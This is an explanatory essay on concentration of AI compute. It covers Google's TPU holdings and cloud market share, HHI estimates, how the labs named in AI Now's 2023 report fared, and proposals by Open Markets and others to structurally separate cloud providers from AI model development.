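# Google Cloud and the debate over compute concentration in frontier AI

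## How much AI compute Google owns and rents out

Google Cloud rents out machines in Google's data centres, so customers can run their software without buying their own. It is one of the three big clouds, along with Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure. Their customers include frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the state of the art. Most frontier labs own few of the chips they use. Critics such as the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of AI companies, and the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank, argue that this lets a few large clouds decide which labs survive. Others answer that the clouds compete for the labs' business, and that a large lab can play them off against each other. Both sides need to know how concentrated the supply of computing is and how much of it Google controls.

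The industry calls that supply compute, meaning the chips, data centres and software that train and run AI models, or the amount of calculation they deliver. A frontier lab first needs compute to develop a model. A training run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the experiments before it can take more calculation than the run itself. After release, every answer to a user takes further calculation, which engineers call inference. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that gathers data on the AI industry, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between development and inference in 2025. By the end of that year its data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts, about the power draw of 1.5 million American homes, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier.

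The five American hyperscalers, named for the scale of their data centres, are Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. All except Meta run a large public cloud. AI labs rent chips, storage and networking from these clouds, which also sell other businesses access to finished models. Specialist AI clouds such as CoreWeave are newer and mainly rent out AI chips.

Most of those chips come from Nvidia. Google buys Nvidia chips too, but it also designs its own, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), with the chip company Broadcom. Until recently, outsiders could use TPUs only by renting them on Google Cloud. In October, Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, told investors that Google now also puts TPU systems into customers' own data centres and supplies them to other providers, including Oracle. Haranas (2026) reported in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary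 Demand’* that Kurian counted more than 100 significant TPU customers.

Google therefore designs chips and sells cloud computing. It also owns Google DeepMind, which trains the Gemini models and competes with labs that rent from Google Cloud. Google invests in some of those labs, including Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, so it is Anthropic's supplier, shareholder and competitor. Asad Ramzanali notes in *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, an essay for Issues in Science and Technology, that all three big clouds are significant investors in Anthropic. Economists call one company's ownership of several stages of production vertical integration. Ramzanali treats Google's vertical integration as a reason to regulate, while Kurian presents it to customers as an advantage because the parts work together.

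### Third by revenue, first by chips

Ramzanali puts Amazon's share of cloud revenue at 29%, Microsoft's at 20% and Google's at 13%, the same figures that Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gives for the third quarter of 2025. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026), which uses newer Synergy data, reports that a year later Amazon had fallen to 26% and Microsoft to 19%, while Google had risen to 16%. Over that year the market grew by 55%, to $168 billion for the quarter, and Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $30.7 billion.

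The three together held 61% of the market in 2023, 63% in 2025, and about 61% in 2026. Some of the share they lost went to newcomers. SpaceX, which now owns the AI lab xAI, has 3%, and CoreWeave and Anthropic have 2% each. Google is gaining on the two clouds ahead of it but is still third.

The order changes if one counts AI chips. Chips differ too much in speed for a plain count to be useful, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts them into H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. A seventh-generation TPU can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

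Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). TPUs supplied almost 4 million of these (confidence interval 3.1 to 4.5 million), and Google's other AI chips supplied only about a million. Meta, which relies mostly on Nvidia, owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents in all, as estimated in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so Google's lead over Meta depends on TPUs.

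### How Epoch AI makes the estimate

No public register of chip owners exists, so Epoch AI estimates ownership from financial data. Its *Methodology* starts with the total sales of each kind of chip, which it derives mainly from the makers' revenue and average prices. Working out who bought Nvidia's chips is harder. Nvidia has told investors that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and analysts have estimated how that half divides among them. Epoch AI checks the analysts' estimates against the companies' capital spending and adjusts them where the two disagree. For example, it raised Meta's share for 2025 from about 11% to about 13%. It puts Google's share at about 8% up to 2024 and about 9% in 2025.

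The next correction is for bulk discounts, because hyperscalers get more chips per dollar than the average customer. If hyperscalers make up a share *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else, they get (1 − *hd*) / (1 − *d*) times as many chips per dollar as the average price implies. If *h* is one half and *d* is 5% to 10%, the factor is between 1.03 and 1.06.

Epoch AI assigns every TPU delivered up to the end of 2025 to Google, because Google rented them out but did not sell them. The uncertainty in Google's total therefore comes mainly from how many TPUs exist and how powerful they are, and much less from who owns them. Estimates for Microsoft and Oracle depend far more on how Nvidia's sales are divided among buyers.

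Using the same method, Epoch AI found that the five hyperscalers' combined share rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% in the fourth quarter of 2025. It then corrected its world total in April 2026, which had been about 5% too high because it counted about a million of Oracle's H100-equivalents twice (Epoch AI, *Changelog*, 2026). An error of that size changes Google's share by about one percentage point.

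The ownership data end with 2025, and Google's share could have risen or fallen since then. Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with about half as much computing capacity as all the TPUs Google had at the end of 2025. But Google no longer gets all of these chips. Anthropic has begun to buy TPUs outright, and Epoch AI expected it to take 10% to 20% of the year's production. Total AI computing capacity has also grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

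The figures have other limits, and Epoch AI is open about them:

- Sales run ahead of use. Of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025, perhaps 12 to 16 million were running in data centres.
- The unit reflects peak speed on paper. Memory and software also decide how useful a chip is, and Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training.
- Meta and Microsoft make some AI chips of their own, which the count omits.
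- Ownership is informal. Outside investors hold part of some data centres that Epoch AI assigns to a single company.

Google owns more AI chips than any other company, but its AI lab, DeepMind, gets only part of that compute. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, a share that includes business customers' use of Gemini. DeepMind shares the other half with uses such as the systems that choose advertisements. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind used about 1.58 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a range from 1.0 to 2.5 million. OpenAI, the leading independent lab, used about 1.74 million and rented almost all of its hardware. The ranges overlap so much that either lab could have been ahead, so Google's lead in chip ownership did not clearly give DeepMind more compute than OpenAI.

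### How concentrated is the market?

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100. The Merger Guidelines that the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission issued in December 2023 classify a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The previous guidelines, from 2010, set the threshold at 2,500.

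Ramzanali's revenue shares contribute 1,410 points (29² + 20² + 13²), and the 2026 shares contribute 1,293. The smaller firms in Synergy's ranking add only about 65 points, because squaring gives small shares very little weight.

Google's 25% share of chip ownership contributes 625. The five hyperscalers' 71% of 20 million is about 14.2 million H100-equivalents, and subtracting Google's and Meta's chips leaves nearly 7 million for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. An assumed split of roughly 3.5, 2.5 and 1 million, which fits Epoch AI's estimates of their purchases, brings the five companies' contribution to about 1,240. An even three-way split would give about 1,150, so the exact division makes little difference to the result.

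Either way, the market looks only moderately concentrated. But a lab cannot rent from Meta, which Epoch AI lists as having no cloud division. If the market includes only the four owners with large public clouds, it totals 12 million H100-equivalents. Google then holds 42%, Microsoft 29%, Amazon 21% and Oracle 8%, and the index rises to about 3,090.

| What counts as the market | Firms in the sum | HHI |
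|---|---|---|
| Cloud revenue, third quarter of 2025 | Big three | 1,410 |
| Cloud revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Big three | 1,293 |
| All AI chips, end of 2025 | Five hyperscalers | about 1,240 |
| Chips of the large public clouds only | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle | about 3,090 |
| Large public clouds and CoreWeave | The same four and CoreWeave | about 2,740 |
| The same, with half of Google's chips | The same five | about 2,470 |

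The first three rows give each firm's share of the whole market, and the sum leaves out the small remainder held by others. In the last three rows, the firms in the sum make up the whole market.

None of these measures is right. Cloud revenue covers websites, databases and office systems as well as AI, so Amazon's first place there is weak evidence of who can supply a frontier lab. The count of all AI chips includes millions that are not for rent, which makes the market look more open than it is for a lab. The figure of 3,090 overstates concentration because it treats all 5 million of Google's H100-equivalents as available to rent and leaves out the specialist clouds. CoreWeave, the largest of them, had about 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and adding it lowers the index to about 2,740. Also counting only the half of Google's compute that goes to Google Cloud lowers the index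 to about 2,470 and makes Microsoft the largest supplier. This last figure is still well above the 2023 threshold, though just under the 2010 one.

Even the last adjustment is debatable. Microsoft and Amazon keep chips for their own use too, and there is no comparable figure for how many. Google can also move capacity between DeepMind and Google Cloud, so a lab that fears a shortage has reason to care about the whole 5 million, including the chips Google keeps for itself.

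A company can serve its users from many data centres, but a large training run works best with many chips in one place. In July 2026, Epoch AI counted just over 60 very large AI data centres in the world, finished or under construction (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). Some of the biggest already have a main tenant. The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle buys the chips and OpenAI uses them, had about 510,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana had about 500,000 at the end of 2025, and much of Anthropic's compute was there. CoreWeave's total across all its sites at that time was less than twice as large as either campus. A new lab that wanted a campus of that size would have fewer suppliers to choose from than any row of the table suggests.

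## AI Now's 2023 report and what became of the labs it named

The AI Now Institute made an early case against the big cloud companies. In June 2023 its managing director, Sarah Myers West, and a research fellow, Jai Vipra, responded to a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into cloud computing, and that autumn they published a longer report, *Computational Power and AI*. It traces the supply of compute from chip design to data centres and finds a handful of companies in control at several points.

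The June submission, *Comments on the Business Practices of Cloud Computing Providers* (Vipra and West, 2023), makes the bolder claim that an AI developer's fortunes depend on getting an early deal for access with one of a few cloud providers, such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google. The claim can now be checked, more than three years later, because the submission names many of the best-known labs of the day.

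### From scarce chips to dependent labs

Vipra and West argue that anyone who wanted to compete at the top had to build something bigger than the current best model, because by 2023 researchers had largely concluded that models improve with more compute. They put the full cost of training GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, at probably more than $100 million. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips cost $300,000 to $400,000, and the waiting list was long. Older chips were not a practical alternative, because by the estimate Vipra and West cite, the newest AI chips did 33 times as much work per dollar.

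A lab could in principle build its own data centres, but Vipra and West considered this prohibitively expensive. Key parts were in short supply, and few engineers knew how to get the most out of thousands of chips. Vipra and West cited the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which found companies spending more than 80% of their capital on compute.

That left the cloud providers, which offered the big labs deep discounts to win market share. The discount could come with an investment, sometimes before the lab had launched a product. In the main example, Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI, became OpenAI's only cloud provider and got the exclusive right to sell its cloud customers access to OpenAI's models.

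A cloud provider that also builds models, or owns part of a lab, has a motive to favour them over other customers. Vipra and West argue that while chips are short, it can reserve them for its own models and for the labs it has invested in. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission raised much the same concern in a blog post that month. But this is an argument from incentives, and neither the submission nor the report has much evidence of cloud providers acting on them. The clearest example of rationing in either is Microsoft, which reportedly limited its own internal teams' access to AI hardware in 2023.

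A cloud can also make it hard to leave. Software written for one company's chips needs work before it runs well on another's, so some AI companies avoided chips designed by the clouds. The evidence is better on how the clouds attract small start-ups. Kim and Widder (2025), in *‘Big Cloud’ is Building Power via Pervasive Investments*, analysed the big three's deals in Crunchbase, a database of investments. The three were the sole investor in 53% to 57% of the deals they joined, compared with an average of 34% for Apple, Meta, Tesla and Nvidia. More than half of Google's investments went through accelerators, programmes that give young companies money, contacts and computing credits, and some of Google's require participants to use Google Cloud. Amazon offered AI start-ups $300,000 in credits, three times what it offered others. By the time the credits run out, the start-up has built its product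 on one cloud and may have to pay to move its data. But most of these companies are far smaller than a frontier lab, and a lab that spends billions on compute can bargain over terms that a start-up has to accept.

Vipra and West also blame concentration for what they call toxic competition, in which cloud companies rush out AI products without enough testing in order to be first. This fits poorly with the rest of their argument, because a company safe from its rivals would have little reason to rush.

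### Google in 2023

Google was a distant third in cloud computing when Vipra and West wrote, with 10% of the market in the first quarter of 2023, behind Amazon's 32% and Microsoft's 23%. Google claimed a stronger position in AI, saying that 70% of generative AI start-ups used Google Cloud. Vipra and West tell readers to treat that figure skeptically. They are right, because a start-up can use several clouds at once and the figure does not show where start-ups train their models.

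Their evidence on individual deals is firmer. Google had invested $300 million in Anthropic for a 10% stake and become its "preferred" cloud provider. Google was also the preferred provider for Cohere, a Canadian lab that sells to businesses, and had invested in Runway, a video-generation company that had previously preferred Amazon's cloud. But Anthropic was hardly tied to Google. In September 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and Vipra and West were no longer sure that Google was still its preferred provider.

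DeepMind is a better example of what Vipra and West fear. It was an independent London lab until Google bought it in 2014, a sale they attribute mainly to the cost of compute. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other AI lab, Google Brain. The two labs had been competing for time in Google's data centres, and Vipra and West call this competition the most critical factor in the merger.

AI Now's 2023 report also includes facts that count against its argument. Nvidia did not want to depend on a few huge customers that were designing their own chips, so it gave smaller clouds such as CoreWeave early access to the H100. It invested $100 million in CoreWeave, which then borrowed $2.3 billion against its chips. Microsoft was soon renting from CoreWeave in a deal that could be worth billions. Oracle had only 5% of the cloud market, but it had wired its data centres so well for AI that it could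 beat larger rivals on price and speed. Some start-ups chose Oracle because it did not compete with them, although it had reportedly considered building a language model too.

In a 2025 follow-up, the AI Now Institute answered the point about CoreWeave by citing documents from the company's stock market listing, which revealed heavy debts and an almost complete dependence on big technology companies, especially Microsoft. A lab that rented from CoreWeave would still have avoided renting from a company with competing models. But CoreWeave could hardly have grown as it did without the hyperscalers' business, so it was a weaker check on them than its size suggested.

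### Seven labs, three years later

| Lab | Compute supplier in 2023 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft | A leading lab, no longer tied to one cloud |
| Anthropic | Google, then Amazon as well | A leading lab, with both as shareholders |
| Inflection | Microsoft | Lost its chief executive to Microsoft in 2024 |
| Cohere | Google | In business, merging with Aleph Alpha |
| Mistral | Had H100s, supplier not named | In business, with its own infrastructure |
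| Character.ai | Oracle | Lost its founders to Google in 2024, now bankrupt |
| Adept | Oracle | Lost its chief executive to Amazon in 2024 |

OpenAI fits AI Now's account best, at least at first. Vipra and West say it changed from a non-profit to a for-profit partnership because it needed chips and was short of cash after Elon Musk left. In 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that OpenAI was so short of chips that it would be better if fewer people used its product. OpenAI has since won the right to use other suppliers, but Microsoft gave up little. The AI Now Institute reported in 2025 that Microsoft still had access to OpenAI's intellectual property and took 20% of its revenue. Anthropic needed cloud providers just as much, but it took money and chips from two of them and now has other suppliers too.

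Inflection, which made a chatbot called Pi, raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and was one of the few Microsoft customers with access to H100s. Its cloud deal with Microsoft did not keep the company together. In March 2024 its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, left to run Microsoft's consumer AI business. It is hard to tell from his move alone whether Inflection lacked chips, money or customers.

In June 2024, Amazon similarly hired the chief executive and part of the team of Adept, which built AI agents for office work, and licensed Adept's technology. Adept said that continuing with its original plan would have meant spending much of its effort on raising money for its own models. That partly supports AI Now, since compute would have been the main expense.

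Character.ai, whose users talk to chatbots that play characters, is the clearest failure of the seven. In August 2024, Google hired its founders and licensed its technology (McKim, 2026, *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups*) for $2.7 billion (Siegler, 2026, *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room*). What remained of the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. It cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), and its managers did not blame compute. Several families had sued, claiming that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). The company also had serious trouble with revenue (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Disney,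 which had hired the chief executive the month before, agreed to buy some of the assets for $20 million.

These reasons explain the bankruptcy, but not why Character.ai's founders had left for Google two years earlier. Both AI labs that Vipra and West name as Oracle customers lost their leaders to hyperscalers, so renting from a neutral supplier did not protect them from the companies they had hoped to avoid.

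Mistral and Cohere both sell sovereign AI, meaning systems that a government or company can run under its own control, and both have found backers outside the big three. Cohere signed its merger agreement with Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, in September 2026, and says the deal still needs regulatory approval. Schwarz Group, which owns the Lidl supermarkets, will invest €500 million and supply compute from its own cloud, StackIT. CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, gives these details and lists Cohere's annual recurring revenue as $240 million. Schwarz is building a German data centre with room for 100,000 AI chips.

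Mistral, a French lab, has become a supplier of compute itself. Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft strikes 'multi-billion dollar' deal for Mistral's AI computing power* reports that Microsoft agreed in July 2026 to pay to use Mistral's European infrastructure, partly to run Microsoft's own cloud services. In September Mistral raised €3 billion in a round led by Samsung, at a valuation above €21 billion. In *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, Mistral presents control of its own compute as a way to keep customers from depending on a single vendor.

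Building its own compute supply looked out of reach for a start-up in 2023, so Mistral is a counterexample, though only a partial one because Microsoft's payments will fund the expansion. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Microsoft to fund Mistral’s European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal* that Microsoft took no new shares in return, but that the deal revived old questions about sovereignty. Neither Mistral nor Cohere has caught up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make the strongest models of late 2026. The two companies show that a lab can stay in business without a big cloud company's backing, which is easier than staying at the frontier.

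Two labs that started in 2023 did not rely on a big American cloud company as a backer. Musk launched xAI that summer, and it built its own large data centres. Now part of SpaceX, it also rents out compute to others, including Anthropic. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, grew out of a hedge fund that already owned chips. Each had a rich founder or parent, which few new labs have.

### What seven labs can show

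Four of the seven labs had a deal with one of the big three cloud providers in 2023. If a lab counts as surviving when it still runs its own affairs and has kept its leaders, three of those four survived (OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere), as did one of the other three (Mistral). This fits AI Now's claim, but it is weak evidence. Picking four of the seven labs at random would yield at least three with such deals 37% of the time (13 of 35 possible combinations).

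The choice of labs is also a problem, because Vipra and West named companies that were already prominent and mostly well funded. Their theory predicts that some labs will never get enough chips to become known, and those labs would be missing from the list.

Even a much larger sample would not show whether cloud deals determined how the labs fared. Cloud providers want to invest in labs that look likely to win, so OpenAI and Anthropic may have attracted the best deals because they had strong researchers and promising models. The effect of capital is especially hard to separate from that of compute, since a lab with enough money can buy chips and a cloud provider's investment often comes back to it as payment for computing. Talent looks like a better explanation for Inflection, Adept and Character.ai, whose staff the hyperscalers hired. Revenue matters too, and Character.ai had millions of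 users but did not earn enough from them.

The hyperscalers' power lay in being able to offer founders more money and compute than they could raise alone, and three of the seven labs lost their leaders that way. None of these accounts describes a cloud cutting a lab off or refusing to sell it chips. AI Now's report recommends scrutinizing acquisitions more closely, separating clouds from AI development, and making clouds serve all customers equally. Scrutiny of acquisitions comes closest to addressing what happened, though it would have to cover deals in which the buyer hires the staff and leaves the company behind.

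### The objection from efficiency

All of this assumes that a lab needs a lot of compute to stay near the top. Chinese labs are the main reason to doubt it. Their best models trail the American leaders only by months, even though five hyperscalers own 71% of the world's AI chips and Chinese companies share the rest with every other buyer. American export controls also kept Nvidia's best chips from them, although they can rent some chips abroad, which ownership figures don't include. If good engineering can make up for such a large disadvantage, the owners of the chips have less power over everyone else.

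In January 2025, DeepSeek released a model comparable to OpenAI's latest at a fraction of the compute cost, and Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17% in a day. The AI Now Institute replied that little had changed for cloud companies. It pointed out that the low figure was for the final training run, and that the new reasoning models still depended on scale for their advantage because they do much of their calculation while answering. Cheaper models would also attract more use, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox, so total demand for compute would probably grow. Cloud companies would profit from controlling compute if it stayed scarce, and from lower costs if it became plentiful.

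The reply is persuasive about the clouds' profits. Amazon's shares rose on the day Nvidia's fell, which suggests that investors agreed. But it does not establish which labs will survive. If good models become cheap to train, more labs could make one, even if they all then pay a cloud to run it. The argument is also hard to test, because it holds that the clouds win whether compute is scarce or plentiful.

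AI Now's other answer was that DeepSeek had probably relied on OpenAI's work through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. If so, developing a low-cost model this way still depends on someone else paying to develop an expensive one. In 2023, however, Vipra and West had doubted that distillation could be so effective. They cited research on small models trained on ChatGPT's answers, which had picked up its style but little of its ability. Using a larger base model closed the gap, but adding more imitation data did not. The two positions are compatible if distillation works well for a lab that already has a large, well-trained model, but then distillation cannot fully explain DeepSeek.

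People closer to the industry also disagree. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. That November, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that one American official described distillation as Washington's main explanation for the narrow gap between American and Chinese models. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. If the official is right, Chinese labs owe their position largely to compute that American labs paid for, and would fall behind without access to American models' outputs. If distillation is only one factor among several, a lab can get within months of the frontier with far fewer chips than the leaders have, and AI Now's 2023 argument applies mainly to labs that want to be first.

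## The Open Markets proposal to separate clouds from their owners

In 2023 AI Now listed separating clouds from AI development as one of many remedies. The Open Markets Institute has made separation a central demand, and wants Amazon, Google and Microsoft to give up most of their cloud businesses. Lawyers call this structural separation, because it bars one company from owning two linked businesses. The Hepburn Act of 1906 stopped US railroads from carrying goods for companies in which they had a stake. A railroad that owned coal mines had an incentive to give its own coal the best service, and critics see the same incentive for cloud companies that train AI models. A newer precedent is EU energy law, which requires companies to separate their gas and electricity transmission networks from production and supply.

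The Open Markets Institute's *AI in the Public Interest* (2023), published seven weeks after AI Now's report, asked governments to recognise cloud computing as essential infrastructure, take it away from the largest platforms and regulate it as a public utility. The institute published a fuller plan, *Engineering the Cloud Commons*, in May 2025. More recently, von Thun and Colville's *Taming the Hyperscalers* proposed a more gradual approach for Europe. It called on the EU to enforce its existing laws rigorously and move towards full ownership separation or, failing that, functional separation. Under functional separation, Google would still own Google Cloud but would have to run it at arm's length.

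### What the plan would require

The 2025 plan combines utility regulation, forced sales and public spending. A dedicated regulator would audit the clouds, test how they cope with failures and make their systems work together so that customers could move their data. It would also impose a common-carrier duty, a legal duty to serve all customers on fair and equal terms. The Open Markets Institute's *Cloud & AI Development Act*, a 2025 submission to an EU consultation on a law of that name, specifies that clouds would have to publish their prices, show that these were in proportion to costs and offer them to everyone. They could no longer tailor discounts or credits to individual customers.

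Under that last rule, a start-up would pay the same rates as Anthropic, as intended. But frontier labs now get some of the deepest discounts, and a lab that has negotiated one would pay more unless the clouds cut their prices for everyone.

The forced sales would turn the three cloud businesses into independent companies. Open Markets argues that a cloud would then have no reason to favour its former parent's other products, and that the parent could no longer use products such as operating systems to draw customers to its cloud. The institute also says the sales would reduce market concentration, but this is doubtful because Google Cloud would have the same market share under a new owner, so the HHI would not change. The case for separation rests on conflicts of interest, and separation would do little about the small number of suppliers.

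Under the Open Markets proposal, governments would move some of their own contracts to smaller clouds and pay for "public compute" for researchers, non-profits and start-ups that the market serves badly. In 2023 Vipra and West wrote that a similar American plan, the National AI Research Resource, would probably have to sign a contract with one of the big clouds while chips were scarce, even though its designers wanted at least 18 providers.

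Open Markets does not expect the state to replace private clouds, and in 2025 it doubted that Europe needed to match their scale. Its submission cited diminishing returns from very large training runs and warned of an investment bubble. The cloud market has since boomed, and no public programme is likely to match its scale.

### Where the other proposals differ

In 2023, the law professors Narechania and Sitaraman made a similar case in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They would separate clouds from the AI models and applications that run on them, and add equal-access rules because an independent cloud could still pick its customers or charge some of them too much. They consider equal-access rules alone second best. A regulator can check whether a company owns both businesses much more easily than it can find each unfair price or delay, and customers might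 be afraid to complain about a supplier they depend on.

Ramzanali (2025), a colleague of Sitaraman's at Vanderbilt University, turned the idea into a draft law in *How to Regulate the Cloud*. The draft would give companies 12 months to comply. After that, no company that sold basic computing, or the tools for building software on it, could own a business that sold AI models, AI applications or finished software. The two kinds of business could not share directors or staff, and anyone harmed by a violation could sue for triple damages.

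| Proposal | Cloud and AI models | Cloud and chip design | Clouds covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vipra and West | Separate | Separate | Cloud providers in general |
| Narechania and Sitaraman | Separate | May stay together | Cloud providers in general |
| Ramzanali | Separate | No restriction | All that sell basic computing, whatever their size |
| Open Markets Institute | Separate | Not specified | Amazon, Google and Microsoft |

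These groups know each other well, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently. The Open Markets Institute invited Sitaraman and AI Now's co-executive director, Amba Kak, to speak at its 2025 conference on the plan, and both Vanderbilt papers acknowledge comments from Sarah Myers West of AI Now.

Ramzanali sets no minimum company size, arguing that small businesses play no meaningful part in the cloud market and that new entrants should meet the same standards. But Mistral and SpaceX both train models and rent out compute, so each would probably have to give up one of the two businesses, even though they are among the few new suppliers that have appeared since 2023. Open Markets avoids this problem by naming the three companies it wants to break up.

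### If Google had to sell Google Cloud

If Google Cloud were separated from Google and kept the half of Google's compute that it now uses, it would start with the equivalent of about 2.5 million H100s, based on figures for the end of 2025. DeepMind was using less than the other half, so it could probably continue its work without renting compute from anyone.

Ramzanali's bill exempts private clouds, meaning computers that a company runs for its own use. Ramzanali accepts that companies such as Meta could go on training models on their own chips, and Google could do the same. A new lab competing with DeepMind would still face a rival with millions of chips.

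Google would have to serve Gemini's business customers from its own data centres or rent capacity from its former subsidiary. Read literally, the bill covers any business that makes AI models available to customers, exempting only AI that improves the cloud's own operations. It would therefore also stop the new company from selling access to models made by others, as Google Cloud does with Anthropic's Claude, and the independent labs the bill is meant to protect would lose one of the places where they sell their models.

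It is less clear who would get the TPU. Vipra and West would separate clouds from chip design because a cloud's own chips can lock customers in. The TPU designers could then stay with Google or form their own company. Narechania and Sitaraman would let chips and cloud stay together if regulators decided this improved service. In that case the designers would leave with Google Cloud, and DeepMind would have to buy its chips from the separated cloud company.

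If the chip designers stayed with Google, the new cloud would depend for most of its AI chips on a company whose models compete with its customers' models. Google could then favour DeepMind through chip sales rather than chip rentals. A common-carrier duty that applied only to clouds would not prevent this. Vipra and West would extend the duty to other key suppliers of compute, and Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that chip designers might have to serve customers equally while chips are scarce.

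The sale would end one conflict of interest. Google rents chips to Anthropic while DeepMind competes with it, and when chips are scarce, Google decides who gets them. An independent Google Cloud would gain nothing by favoring DeepMind, and Google would no longer have a cloud supplier's information about how Anthropic uses the chips it rents. But unless the order also covered Google's shares in Anthropic, Google would remain both a shareholder and a competitor. If it kept the TPU, it would also remain a supplier, because Anthropic now buys some TPUs outright.

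### The case against a break-up

Google could answer that its chips, data centres and models work better because it designs them together. DeepMind can tell the chip designers what its next models will need, and engineers can plan data centres around chips that do not exist yet. *The Cloud is Not a Railroad*, a post on the technology blog High Scalability, rejects the railroad comparison and the rule that a company may own a platform or use it, but not both. A cloud is harder to divide than a railroad and a coal mine. Ramzanali himself says that separating basic computing from the software tools sold with it is not feasible today, which is why the bill keeps them together.

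Narechania and Sitaraman's version would preserve much of the efficiency, since chips and data centres could stay under one owner and only the models would be separated. Anthropic runs its models on TPUs without belonging to Google, and OpenAI reached the frontier on chips designed by Nvidia, so a company can reach the frontier without designing its own chips. Google would probably still lose some efficiency, because although separate companies can cooperate closely, a lab may tell its own chip designers things that it would hide from a supplier.

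A second worry is that independent clouds would build less. Ramzanali acknowledges that the parent companies have ample money and act as anchor tenants, large customers whose business helps a cloud grow. But an independent cloud might also attract customers who dislike buying from a competitor, which was part of Oracle's appeal to AI start-ups in 2023. CoreWeave has no rich parent and still borrowed enough to build on a large scale, though it needed the hyperscalers' business to do so. Google Cloud would start with about three times as many chips as CoreWeave had at the end of 2025 and could sign a long contract with its former parent.

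The proposed price rules look like a bigger threat to investment than the change of owner. If a regulator kept prices close to costs, a cloud company would have less to gain from building data centres years before it was sure of customers. Ramzanali's bill would also ban committed-spend discounts, which customers get for promising to spend a certain amount. Those promises reduce the risk of building data centres. Governments could separate the clouds from their owners without adopting either rule.

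ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank that favours free trade, prefers a lighter approach in which competition authorities step up case-by-case action against practices such as bundling and discriminatory licensing. It objects to regulation that targets individual innovative firms. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that cases take years and deal with one practice at a time, and that American courts have narrowed the relevant law over four decades. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Gatekeepers in the Cloud* argues for cloud neutrality, which would regulate how cloud providers treat their customers without changing who owns the providers. This would suit a lab that mainly fears losing its place in the queue for chips, provided the regulator could see how providers allocate them.

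Another objection is that separation could make AI harder to govern. Some researchers want compute providers to secure their infrastructure and help regulators oversee AI development, for instance by checking who is running very large training jobs. That is easier with a few large providers than with hundreds of small ones. But selling Google Cloud would give regulators only one more large owner of chips to watch, and the new company would still have its customer records. Vipra and West even expect separation to help, because it would make clear which company was responsible for a model's safety.

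The governance objection applies better to another part of Ramzanali's bill, which would require cloud providers to verify the identity of certain foreign customers but drop a proposed duty to report on the training of large AI models. Ramzanali cites civil society groups that considered the duty unworkable and unrelated to any proven risk. Without that duty, regulators would know who these customers were but would know much less about what they were training.

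### What the authorities have done

The best evidence for the critics is a January 2025 study by US Federal Trade Commission staff. It covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. According to Ramzanali, the deals included equity, revenue sharing, spending commitments, and rights to control, exclusivity and information. The cloud providers also gave better prices to their business partners, especially the AI labs they had invested in.

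The study also found that one hyperscaler had given a start-up lower priority for scarce chips in order to serve a large AI partner. Vipra and West had predicted this in 2023, when there was little evidence of it. This is only one case, and Ramzanali does not name the hyperscaler, so it may not have been Google. An equal-access rule would have covered the case directly, but separation might not have, because an independent cloud can also put its largest customer first.

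The study did not accuse any company of breaking the law. Separation was already familiar at the FTC, and the agency's *Tech Summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists it among the ideas raised at the event. Bills to separate digital platforms from businesses that compete with their users have had bipartisan support in Congress, but Ramzanali told The American Prospect that the momentum had not been enough to pass them.

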